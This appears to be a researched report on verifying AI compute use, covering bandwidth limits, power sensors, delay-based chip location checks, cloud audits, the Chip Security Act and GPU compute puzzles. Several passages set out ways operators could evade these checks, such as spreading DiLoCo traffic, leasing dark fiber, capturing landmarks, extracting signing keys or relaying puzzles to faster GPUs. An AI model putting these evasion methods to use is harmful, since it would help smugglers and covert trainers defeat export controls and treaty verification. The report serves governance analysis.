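A simpler form of network monitoring measures only how much data passes between groups of GPUs. During training, copies of a model on different servers repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections each copy calculates for the weights. During inference, when the model answers users, each copy can work alone and exchanges little more than questions and answers. A low limit on traffic between servers should therefore block large training runs without affecting permitted inference.

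In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate how fast a server would need to send data when training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, and when using it to answer users. Each training step produces 1.3 terabytes of gradients, so at one step every 10 seconds, a server would have to send more than 100 gigabytes a second. A server with 72 GPUs answering users would need about 1.4 megabytes a second.

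They then tested the idea on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, connected by a 100-gigabit link. They ran two language-model training jobs and three kinds of inference, and logged the traffic between the servers:

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second on average |
| Training with infrequent exchanges | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second |
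| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 megabytes per second |
| Generating video | Below 1 megabyte per second |
| Generating text | About 0.01 megabytes per second on average |

An alarm set at 1 megabyte per second separated all the training from all the inference. Loading a model onto the GPUs also exceeded the limit, so a working system would need an exception for that, such as allowing models to be loaded only from a server that the verifier has checked. The limit might also have to be somewhat higher in real data centers, since 1 megabyte per second is less than the researchers' estimate for a 72-GPU server.

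The training with infrequent exchanges was meant to evade the alarm. It used DiLoCo, in which each server trains alone for many steps, here 500, before the servers combine their results. DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still more than 100 times the limit.

A more careful operator could spread those 100 gigabytes evenly. The transfer would take about 28 hours at 1 megabyte per second, or 50 hours if a second alarm were set at 2 gigabytes an hour. That might be tolerable for the 8-billion-weight model in the test. If traffic grows in proportion to the model, the same number of exchanges for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than three months even at the faster rate. The limit is therefore a better defense against large models than small ones. Its effectiveness also depends heavily on where it is set. US officials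 once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group of chips, and the DiLoCo run would have stayed within it.

Better training methods could weaken the limit further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Reinforcement learning, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test, is even harder to classify. The model generates many answers and trains on the best ones, so most of the computation is inference.

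Their prototype was also easy to deceive because the monitoring software ran on the operator's own servers and took a reading only every 15 seconds. An operator could send bursts between readings until the hourly alarm went off. The test is good evidence that training and inference produce different traffic, at least on four GPUs, but little evidence about security. Amodo has separately built a prototype that limits bandwidth with programmable network cards, which moves the control out of the main server.

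Power sensors don't need network access. Kimpson's sensor, which measures electric current, detected every episode of hidden training on one GPU with few false alarms. Earlier work with data from a cooperative computing center identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power, network traffic and processor use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work. A power meter for a whole building can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

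### Timing without trusted hardware

Advocates of timed challenges want a check that works on the chips operators already own, which keep no trustworthy record of their use. Attestation doesn't provide such a record, and people with physical access to servers have broken the protected environments meant to keep secrets from a machine's owner. A timed challenge needs no secret inside the chip, and the operator doesn't have to reveal anything confidential because the verifier supplies the data and the task.

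In exchange, the verifier learns less. A tap can show which model answered which request, but a response time can't.

The main differences between the methods are these:

| Method | What the verifier relies on | State of development in 2026 | Burden on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports signed by the chip | The chip's designer, factory and secret key, and protection against tampering | Attestation exists, but a tamper-resistant meter does not | New or modified hardware, then little disruption |
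| Network taps and recomputation | Its own monitoring devices, and the absence of any hidden connection | Early prototypes | Devices and guards on site, and long storage of traffic |
| Bandwidth limits | A traffic meter the operator can't alter | Software test on four GPUs | A cap on traffic, with exceptions for loading models |
| Power sensors | A sensor the operator can't alter, and honest data to calibrate it | Test on one GPU | Sensors on the power supply |
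| Timed challenges | Knowledge of the fastest possible answer and of the network path | Can run on existing GPUs, but relays remain a problem | Interrupted work, but no site visit |

Timing has a small role in the surveys. Of the 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, only one uses response times, and it uses them to locate a chip. The survey rates the software version as achievable in the near term and attestation strong enough for treaties as needing further research. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on bandwidth or network delay, four include checks on the chip, four include checks outside it, and three include rerunning declared work. The comparison has no category for timed challenges.

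Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about chips in monitored buildings because inspectors can have the power cut as a last resort. They are much less confident about finding hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest belongs to smaller known companies or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. All these methods depend on a reasonably complete list of chips, because a verifier can't challenge, tap or meter a chip it doesn't know about.

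### How a monitored network helps with relays

Network taps could make timed challenges more reliable. If every link out of a group of GPUs has a tap, the taps record both a relayed challenge and its answer. The verifier knows when it sent the challenge, so it can ask the operator to explain the traffic from that moment instead of having to distinguish a few milliseconds of extra delay from ordinary congestion.

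A bandwidth limit without a record of the contents would help much less. A challenge may be only a random number and its answer a short code, so a limit of 1 megabyte per second would let through thousands of challenges and answers every second. The limit would slow large transfers between groups. Moving 64 gigabytes of hidden work out of a GPU's memory to another group would take about 18 hours, though the operator could still move it to the host computer in about a second.

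Taps also allow the verifier to place its clock much closer to the GPUs. In Cankaya's system overview, timed memory challenges are an optional addition to the taps, and the timer sits at the server's network connection. The server can read its main memory in about 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds over a fast direct link. Cankaya expects that, with carefully tuned software, the delay from fetching remotely would be about 10 times the timing noise. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody had demonstrated this.

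Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred GPUs, and a tap doesn't reveal whether an idle GPU is answering a challenge for a busy one in the same group. Challenging the whole group at once would prevent this by keeping every GPU occupied, and the tap would record any help from outside.

This combination is much less convenient than remote timing because someone has to install the taps, inspect the cables and make sure that no unmonitored connection exists. Cankaya's plan includes guards and sensors for radio and sound. The verifier could also have the operator disconnect the group from every other machine during a challenge, leaving only the verifier's own link. No outside helper could then answer, but permitted work that depended on the network would have to stop.

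## Locating a chip by response time, 2024 to 2026

To enforce export controls, a verifier often needs to know only which country a chip is in. In much of the world, an error of several hundred kilometers doesn't change the answer, so ordinary internet delays matter far less than they do when looking for a relay in the next rack. Delay-based location verification applies the distance rule to this easier problem. Brass and Aarne described a version for AI chips in their 2024 report for IAPS. They considered GPS too easy to fake, since researchers had done it with about $200 of equipment. GPS signals also may not reach chips inside a data center.

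### The protocol

The verifier sets up landmarks, which are trusted servers at known locations. Each chip holds a secret signing key of the kind that attestation uses. A check has five steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
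4. The landmark halves the response time and applies the distance rule of 200 kilometers per millisecond. This gives the radius of a circle around the landmark that must contain the chip.
5. Other landmarks do the same. The chip passes if the area where all the circles overlap contains no part of a restricted country.

The chip could also start the exchange, but then the verifier might have to trust the chip's clock.

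The verifier can count the whole response time as travel, so unlike in a compute puzzle, it doesn't need to know how long the calculation should take. Slow signing makes the circle larger than necessary, but the operator can't place the chip outside the circle by signing faster.

Brass and Aarne estimated that at most a few dozen landmarks would cover the world for export controls. Most would be in East Asia, Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, where permitted and restricted countries lie close together. A server would cost about $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run.

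### An example with three landmarks

Brass and Aarne imagined a Japanese company that installs a chip in Tokyo. In real network measurements, a message between data centers in Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip can be at most 933 kilometers from Osaka. The cities are only about 400 kilometers apart, and detours and network equipment account for the rest of the delay. Suppose that the verifier also has landmarks in Sendai and Fukuoka, and that delays there exceed the minimum in the same proportion:

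| Landmark | Distance from Tokyo | One-way time | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | 400 km | 4.7 ms (measured) | 933 km |
| Sendai | 300 km | 3.5 ms (assumed) | 700 km |
| Fukuoka | 890 km | 10.4 ms (assumed) | 2,080 km |

The Osaka circle barely excludes China. The nearest corner of China is about 960 kilometers from Osaka, so an extra quarter of a millisecond of round-trip time would make the chip fail even though its reported location is true. The circle also includes part of North Korea, which Brass and Aarne dismissed because the country's internet connections are so poor. The Sendai circle excludes North Korea and misses China by more than 250 kilometers. The Fukuoka circle includes both Shanghai and Beijing, so it adds nothing, and one landmark close to the chip is more useful than several distant ones.

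Now suppose the company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The measured one-way time from Shanghai to Osaka was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a circle with a radius of 4,848 kilometers that covers most of China. The chip fails the location check, which gives the verifier a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

### What an operator can fake

The buyer in Shanghai can easily make the chip look farther away by delaying its answers or sending them on a detour, but that only enlarges the circles. To pass as a chip in Tokyo, it would have to reach Sendai in 3.5 milliseconds. Sendai is more than 1,900 kilometers from Shanghai, so the trip takes at least 9.7 milliseconds in optical fiber and about 6.5 at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Osaka check alone would be less secure, because a straight radio or laser link from Shanghai would take just over 4.5 milliseconds,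 slightly less than a chip actually in Tokyo needs. Such a link would be very difficult to build, but the possibility is another reason to use a second landmark.

Added delay is more useful against systems that estimate a likely position from typical network speeds, because an operator can shift the estimate by delaying answers to some landmarks more than others. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometers, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. They recommend a hard time limit, so that a late answer never counts as evidence that the chip is in a permitted place.

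An operator can also shorten response times by leasing dark fiber, which is spare optical cable. A private cable avoids congestion and detours. It is still subject to the 200-kilometer rule, but it can help a distant chip pass if the verifier allows extra time for slow connections. The Russian city of Kaliningrad is about 100 kilometers from Gdansk in Poland, so a round trip over a direct cable takes only 1 millisecond. To exclude chips in Kaliningrad, a verifier with a landmark in Gdansk would have to set a limit below 1 millisecond, and chips that are actually in Gdansk might often miss it. Brass and Aarne estimate that leasing a fiber between the two cities would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

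Taking over a landmark would be more effective, because the operator could make the landmark report any response time. One captured server in Tokyo could produce a small false circle that fits inside the large, accurate circles around the other landmarks. Landmarks inside a restricted country would be especially vulnerable to takeover.

The method depends on the signing key staying in the chip. As long as it does, a relay computer in Tokyo can't sign a challenge and has to send it on to the chip in Shanghai, which delays the response. If the operator extracts the key, the computer in Tokyo can sign every challenge promptly while the chip works in Shanghai, and no improvement in timing would reveal the fraud. This is one reason researchers in 2026 tried to replace stored keys with fingerprints of the chips.

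### How IAPS rates the method

In a later IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compare ten methods that they think could be in use within about a year. They rate delay-based location verification "High" for effectiveness, "Novel" for maturity and "Not Invasive" for the access it requires.

They give several practical reasons. Advanced AI chips already contain suitable keys, so a firmware update could add the check, and nobody would have to visit the data center. The verifier would learn a chip's location almost immediately. A rudimentary version already exists for the H100, and Nvidia's version will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald expect the firmware to cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is far more than the 2024 report's estimate of less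 than $1 million in total for several years, but small compared with a chip maker's profits.

A "High" rating is supposed to mean that a method is difficult to evade for everyone from smuggling brokers to well-funded, state-linked groups, but it reflects the researchers' judgment, not tests. The rating seems fair for brokers but generous for state-linked groups, because the report lists dark fiber and captured landmarks as ways around the check and leaves out stolen keys. Brass and Aarne were more cautious. They expected motivated and sophisticated adversaries to get around the method, and compared it to a spam filter, which is useful even though it misses some spam.

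The check also can't find a chip stored in a crate or warehouse, because the chip has to be running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use it for continuous screening and follow up suspicious results with video or on-site inspections. Inspections can miss fakes that the check would catch, such as non-working replicas of servers, which can't sign a challenge. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they showed inspectors such replicas with serial-number stickers attached.

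Random return requests, also rated "High", would help if an operator had stolen keys. The verifier picks chips by serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a place such as a nearby US embassy. A computer with a copied key can't substitute for the physical chip there, though staff would still have to check for relabeled chips.

### Chips rented from abroad

A location check can't show who is using a chip or for what. GPUs in Tokyo will pass even if a company in Shanghai is renting them over the internet. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, pointed out that US export controls did not prohibit this. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the rules still did not directly cover cloud access in July 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, can attach cloud restrictions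 to an export license. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS broader powers.

Heim and Egan also described a less obvious tactic, in which a country's developers could free their own chips for training by sending many small jobs to foreign clouds. This would not require moving any chips, and each cloud job would look unimportant on its own.

One remedy is to measure how much computing each cloud customer receives. In the compute-provisioning audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the cloud company takes its allocation logs and bills and calculates for each customer:

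operations = peak rate per chip × utilization × time in use × number of chips

Utilization is the fraction of the peak rate that the customer's programs achieve. A customer who ran 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization for 30 days would perform about 10²⁴ operations. If the company can't measure utilization, it can assume a standard value or estimate it from power use. It then checks its totals against the chip-hours it billed and reports twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor.

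If governments limited how much computing a foreign customer may rent, these audits would enforce the limit. They would not show what the customer used the computing for, since 10²⁴ operations give the same total whether they are training or inference. They also depend on the cloud company's own records. Avellar and Grunewald rate them "Medium" for effectiveness and note that a customer could stay below a limit by spreading its work over several companies.

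Heim and Egan suggest that cloud companies use a cryptographic method to compare customers who are close to a limit. Each company would learn which of these customers also rent large amounts of computing from other companies, without seeing those companies' full customer lists. To detect the small jobs that free up chips at home, Heim and Egan would have US cloud companies report every six months the total computing they supply to each region.

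### Work split between cloud accounts

Splitting a large job to avoid a reporting threshold is called compute structuring, after the practice of dividing bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers three forms of it. A developer can train in stages, with each account continuing from the previous account's partly trained model. It can also train in several accounts at once and exchange updates between them, or disguise training as inference or as a non-AI workload such as a weather simulation.

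The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs, and that these companies log basic measurements of each job, verify their customers' identities and share reports on large jobs. It also assumes that developers want to finish training within about 18 months, since a model that takes much longer would be out of date.

A first algorithm classifies individual jobs by comparing their total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers, each with its own limit. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as potential training. If the law requires developers to report runs of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations for a single job, to catch pieces of a larger run.

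A second algorithm adds up a customer's suspicious jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. It flags the customer for inspection if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model in less than three or four years.

Seferis and Fist ran no experiments and gave no detection or false-alarm rates. They argue case by case that the method would work:

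- **Training in stages:** The stages add up to the same total as a single run.
- **Disguise:** Fake activity can raise a job's measurements, but can't lower the computing or bandwidth that the training needs.
- **Training in parallel:** The method fails only if the separate parts need to exchange almost no data.

They considered that last possibility unlikely for leading models. Low-communication training had cut traffic about 500-fold, but only in tests with four servers of eight GPUs each. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's bandwidth experiment gives this view some support, because the traffic was still easy to detect after a large reduction.

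By this argument, splitting a job doesn't hide it from a verifier who can see all the pieces, but whether the verifier can see them depends on the assumptions. The algorithm examines one customer at a time, so an operator with ten shell companies would escape detection unless the identity checks linked them.

False alarms could also be common. Spread over three years, 10²⁶ operations average about 10¹⁸ a second, the combined peak rate of roughly 1,000 H100s. A company running a busy chatbot could easily exceed that. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect few customers of this size, but the number is likely to grow as chips become more powerful.

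### The Chip Security Act

Eight US lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on May 15, 2025. The bill would require companies such as Nvidia to include location technology in AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

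The bill does not prescribe a particular technology. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to verify a location under the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and a signal that a GPU sends when it comes online. These methods provide very different levels of assurance. A company's statement is only as reliable as the company. The signal is hard to fake if a landmark times it and the chip signs it, but much easier to fake if the chip simply reports its own location.

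CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found two gaps in a draft of the bill. The draft gave no method for verifying a location after an attacker had broken into the protected part of the chip, and it set no consequences for users who sent false signals. The first gap matters most for timed checks, since the protected part of the chip would hold the signing key.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied to similar objections from trade associations that prototypes already run on the H100. It also objected that the associations wanted proof from worldwide use before allowing the technology to be used at all. Both sides have a point, because a prototype shows that a chip can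 sign and return a challenge, but not how often chips that are where their owners say they are would fail the location check when thousands are in use. A trial on chips at high risk of smuggling, which Brass and Aarne recommended in 2024, would help settle the question.

Nvidia has released Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. Because it is optional, a smuggler can leave it off. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, according to Reuters, but it has no reason to falsify their location.

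Nvidia has been more positive in private, according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. In an MIT Technology Review article published on November 12, 2026, he said the company's representatives had told him they could meet the requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," though "they never put anything in writing." Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. The account is plausible because CAIS Action Fund quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that location software is "technically feasible to develop."

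Nvidia's position on smuggling has also changed. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Supporters in Congress are trying to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense authorization bill. The House and Senate both released texts of that bill on December 8, 2026, with some differences unresolved, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The negotiated text includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip export bills, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll that draws on other outlets'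 reporting. As of December 9, neither chamber had held its final vote. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid license before it could connect.

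## Compute puzzles as a measure of GPU use, February 2026

A compute puzzle, unlike a location check, is meant to show how much of a chip is free. In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues presented three puzzles and timed them on Nvidia GPUs. Each puzzle loads a different part of the chip, so a hidden program should slow at least one. The researchers also built a residency test for the chip's memory.

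They assume that the operator controls both the host computer and the GPU and may have altered the software on either. They present the puzzles as statistical indicators of use, not as proof.

### Searching for a hash

The first puzzle is a proof of work, a task whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) traces the idea to Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, who suggested in 1992 that email senders do a small calculation for each message, so that sending spam in bulk would take a lot of computation. Bitcoin later used a simpler version to decide who may add the next block of transactions.

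The GPU version has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a salt.
2. The GPU picks a number x and computes a hash of the salt and x together.
3. If the hash, read as a number, is below a target, the GPU returns x. Otherwise it tries another x.
4. The verifier computes that one hash and checks that it is below the target.

No known method is faster than guessing, and halving the target doubles the average number of guesses. Monfared and colleagues used Argon2id, a memory-intensive hash function, and gave each of the GPU's parallel threads 1 megabyte. The search therefore loads both the on-device memory and the CUDA cores, the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units. The memory requirement also makes ordinary processors and custom mining chips less competitive.

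An Nvidia T4, a modest data-center GPU from 2018, took an average of 18.8 seconds per solution over 1,000 solutions. Half took less than 13.2 seconds, but a few took more than a minute. The researchers also collected 300 solutions at each of four difficulty settings, where each step up should double the average time. The averages were 18.6, 41.9, 73.6 and 137.7 seconds, about as close to doubling as one can expect from 300 random searches per setting.

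### Squaring in sequence

The second puzzle is a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps have to follow one another. The GPU starts with a number g, squares it, divides by a very large number N and keeps the remainder. It then squares the remainder, and so on for T rounds. The answer is

y = g^(2^T) mod N

With toy values of g = 4, N = 77 and T = 3, the sequence is 4, 16, 25, 9. In the real puzzle, N is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who knew the primes could skip most of the squarings, so the operator must not choose N.

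Repeating the squarings would take the verifier far too long. The GPU therefore also returns a short proof, using a method by Benjamin Wesolowski:

1. A hash of the puzzle and its answer determines a prime number q.
2. The GPU divides 2^T by q, which gives a quotient k and a remainder r.
3. The GPU computes π = g^k mod N and sends it with the answer.
4. The verifier works out r and accepts if π^q · g^r leaves the same remainder as y when divided by N.

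The check works because qk + r equals 2^T. In the toy example with q = 3, both k and r are 2, so π is 16. The verifier computes 16³ × 4² = 65,536, which leaves the expected remainder of 9 when divided by 77. For a million squarings, the verifier needs only a few hundred multiplications.

A single chain of squarings would use only a small part of a GPU, so the researchers ran 256 independent chains at once to fill the CUDA cores. They also described a way to combine all the proofs into one. In 100 runs on the T4, about a million squarings per chain took 5.216 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds. Two million took 10.278 seconds, and four million took 20.359 seconds.

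### Multiplying matrices

Neither of these puzzles uses the tensor cores, the specialized units that do most of the arithmetic in large AI models. The third puzzle does:

1. The GPU expands the verifier's salt into two large random-looking matrices, A and B.
2. It multiplies them on its tensor cores to get C.
3. It hashes C together with the salt. If the hash is below a target, the GPU returns C. Otherwise it derives a new pair of matrices and starts again.

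At difficulty d, each product has a 1 in 2^d chance of success.

A test by Rūsiņš Freivalds lets the verifier check the multiplication without repeating it. The verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C times r. If C equals A times B, the two columns match. A wrong C passes one round at most half the time, and passes five rounds with new random columns at most 1 time in 32. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, the size used in the experiments, five rounds take about 30 billion operations. The multiplication takes 70 trillion, more than 2,000 times as many.

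GPUs usually round their results, so the two columns may differ slightly even when the GPU calculated correctly. If the verifier tolerated small differences, an operator could do one multiplication instead of hundreds by repeatedly changing the last digits of one entry in C and rehashing the matrix until the hash was low enough. Monfared and colleagues recommend whole-number arithmetic, in which the two columns must match exactly. Even then, a matrix with one altered entry would pass five rounds 1 time in 32. Twenty rounds would reduce this to about one in a million but require four times as much checking.

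The answer also takes a long time to send. The matrix C has about a billion entries, or 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each, which takes more than 3 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit connection. The operator could send the hash of C first to stop the timer, and C itself later.

The researchers collected 100 solutions at each of two difficulties on an H100, averaging 0.24 seconds at difficulty 8 and 1.32 seconds at difficulty 10. These times are too short for the puzzle as the researchers describe it. At its peak rate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, an H100 needs at least 0.07 seconds for one product of this size and more than a minute for the 1,024 products that difficulty 10 requires on average. The researchers must have counted attempts differently in the experiment, perhaps by hashing small blocks of C separately. A verifier would have to settle this before setting a time limit, because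 the limit depends on how much work an answer takes.

### Running language models alongside

To see whether the puzzles reveal other work, Monfared and colleagues ran them while a language model was answering prompts on the same GPU:

| Puzzle and GPU | Language model | Model's memory | Average solve time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search, T4 (300 solutions each) | None | – | 19.0 s | – |
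| | TinyLlama-1.1 | 2 GB | 33.3 s | 75% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 9 GB | 51.6 s | 172% |
| Squaring, T4 (100 runs each) | None | – | 5.13 s | – |
| | TinyLlama-1.1 | 2 GB | 6.87 s | 34% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 9 GB | 9.25 s | 80% |
| | Llama-2 | 12 GB | 6.04 s | 18% |
| Matrix products, H100 (number of runs not stated) | None | – | 2.26 s | – |
| | TinyLlama-1.1 | 2 GB | 3.00 s | 33% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 9 GB | 3.80 s | 68% |
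| | Qwen2.5-72B | 48 GB | 4.69 s | 107% |

Every model slowed every puzzle the researchers paired it with. The evidence is strongest for squaring, where the smallest slowdown was about 50 times the normal variation, so a single run would have been enough to detect it.

However, the slowdown doesn't reliably show how much AI work the chip is doing. Llama-2 took up the most memory on the T4 but slowed the squaring puzzle least, probably because it relied more on the tensor cores and left the CUDA cores relatively free. A verifier who used only one puzzle could miss work that runs mainly on units the puzzle doesn't use.

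The matrix puzzle's baseline time also differs between the two experiments, without explanation. With no language model running, the puzzle took 1.32 seconds in the first experiment and 2.26 seconds in the second, at the same difficulty and matrix size. That difference is larger than the delay TinyLlama caused. Chance can't explain it, and the times in the second experiment vary much less than they should for a random search. The researchers may have timed different amounts of work in the two experiments, which would not affect comparisons within the second.

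None of the models was set up to evade detection. An operator could do this by pausing a model when a puzzle arrives and resuming it afterward. Monfared and colleagues propose sending compute puzzles continuously, so that there is no gap between puzzles in which to run the model undetected.

The researchers ran each of three types of puzzle continuously for 10 minutes alongside each of five language models, from TinyLlama to Qwen2.5-72B. All three types raised power draw and memory use, and the researchers report that the models produced noticeably fewer tokens per second. They show the size of these effects only in bar charts.

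Compute puzzles are easier to justify on idle chips than on busy ones. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so running puzzles nonstop on the 400 idle GPUs in the earlier example would use up to about 280 kilowatts but not delay any permitted work. On the other 600 GPUs, the puzzles would slow the approved model. The verifier would also have to know how much the approved model should delay the puzzles, which changes with the number of users.

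### A time limit for random searches

Luck makes the hash search difficult to time, and the same is true of the matrix puzzle as the researchers describe it. If a GPU makes R tries a second and each try succeeds with probability p, it finds λ = Rp solutions a second on average. The chance that it is still searching after t seconds is

P(T > t) = e^(−λt)

Solve times with this pattern follow an exponential distribution. At an average of one solution per second, 5% of puzzles take more than 3 seconds and nearly 10% take less than a tenth of a second. A GPU that has already searched for a minute is no closer to an answer than one that has just started, because failed tries don't make the next try more likely to succeed.

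A single solve time is therefore almost useless, and the verifier has to add up many. In an appendix, Monfared and colleagues derive a limit for the total time S that a GPU takes to solve n puzzles. The quantity 2λS follows the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics. The verifier accepts the GPU if

S ≤ χ²(2n, 1−α) / (2λ_min) + n·t₀

Here λ_min is the required rate, t₀ is the network allowance for each puzzle, and α is the false-alarm rate for a GPU that exactly meets the requirement.

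Suppose the verifier sends 20 puzzles, requires one solution per second and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. The chi-squared value for 40 degrees of freedom is 55.8, so the time limit is 27.9 seconds plus the network allowance. A GPU at the required rate takes 20 seconds on average and passes 95% of the time. A GPU at half that rate takes 40 seconds on average and passes about 7% of the time. At 90% of the required rate, it passes about 87% of the time, so a 20-puzzle test would usually miss an operator who diverts a tenth of the chip to hidden work. Catching that operator 95% of the time, with the same false-alarm rate, would take nearly 1,000 puzzles, or about 17 minutes of continuous solving.

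The verifier can also fix the duration and count the solutions. With the same 5% false-alarm rate and a required rate of one solution per second, a GPU would have to find about 48 solutions in a minute to pass.

The simpler averaging rule in Algorithm 1, the paper's main procedure, would work badly for random searches because it sets the limit at the average solve time implied by the required rate. For 20 puzzles at one per second, the limit would be 20 seconds in total instead of 27.9, and a GPU running exactly at the required rate would fail 47% of the time. Sending more puzzles wouldn't help, because the limit would still equal the GPU's average. The verifier would have to set the required rate well below the chip's real speed, which would leave spare capacity for hidden work.

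Both rules measure the combined speed of all the machines working on a puzzle. Tries are independent, so two GPUs that each search half the time look the same as one that searches all the time.

### Why randomness hides a relay

Suppose puzzles take one second on average and a relay adds 10 milliseconds to each. The extra delay grows in proportion to the number of rounds n, while the random variation in the total grows only with its square root. To keep both false alarms and missed relays at 5%, the total delay has to reach 2 × 1.645 standard deviations:

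0.010 · n = 3.29 · √n

This gives about 108,000 rounds, or 30 hours of continuous puzzles. If the helper were closer and the relay added only 1 millisecond, the verifier would need 100 times as many rounds, which would take about four months.

The verifier could do much better by looking at the fastest response times instead of the average. A local GPU solves about 1% of these puzzles within 10 milliseconds, and a relayed answer can never arrive that early. If network delay were perfectly steady and each try took almost no time, 300 rounds would be enough, because a local GPU would have only a 5% chance of producing no answer within 10 milliseconds.

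But the operator can defeat this test too, by having the declared GPU work on each puzzle for the first 10 milliseconds, until the helper's first answers can begin to arrive, and then return to its hidden job. This takes about 1% of the declared GPU's time. If the helper is equally fast, the response times follow the same distribution as those of a GPU that solves the puzzles itself, so no statistical test can tell them apart.

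The squaring puzzle's run time varies much less, with a standard deviation of 18 milliseconds. A relay that adds 10 milliseconds would be detectable after about 35 runs, or 3 minutes. That estimate is optimistic for a remote verifier, because the researchers measured the time on the GPU itself, without network noise.

An operator can defeat the squaring puzzle by relaying it to a helper with a faster chip. A helper that squares only 0.2% faster than the T4 gains 10 milliseconds over a 5.2-second run, which cancels the relay delay. One that is 10% faster gains half a second, enough to cover the delay from anywhere on Earth. The T4 is old, so an operator could easily find a faster GPU. The operator could also divide the 256 chains among several machines, because only the steps within a chain must run in order.

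Monfared and colleagues rate the difficulty of outsourcing as "high" for the hash search and "medium" for the other two puzzles. These ratings are reasonable if the helper is an ordinary processor or a much weaker GPU, but too high if it is another GPU of the same model. Their experiments with the three puzzles did not include a relay.

### Proofs of useful work and the Pearl network

Even if the declared GPU solves every puzzle itself, the products it computes are of no use to anyone. Operators would prefer a puzzle that gives them credit for work they have to do anyway. Komargodski and colleagues designed one, called cuPOW, for a cryptocurrency whose miners could earn coins while running AI models. The miner chooses the matrices, which might come from a language model answering a user:

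1. The miner computes a hash of its two matrices, A and B.
2. The hash determines two noise matrices, E and F, which the miner can't predict.
3. The miner multiplies A + E by B + F in small blocks and hashes the intermediate results. A low enough hash wins a reward.
4. The miner removes the effect of the noise and is left with A times B, the product it wanted.

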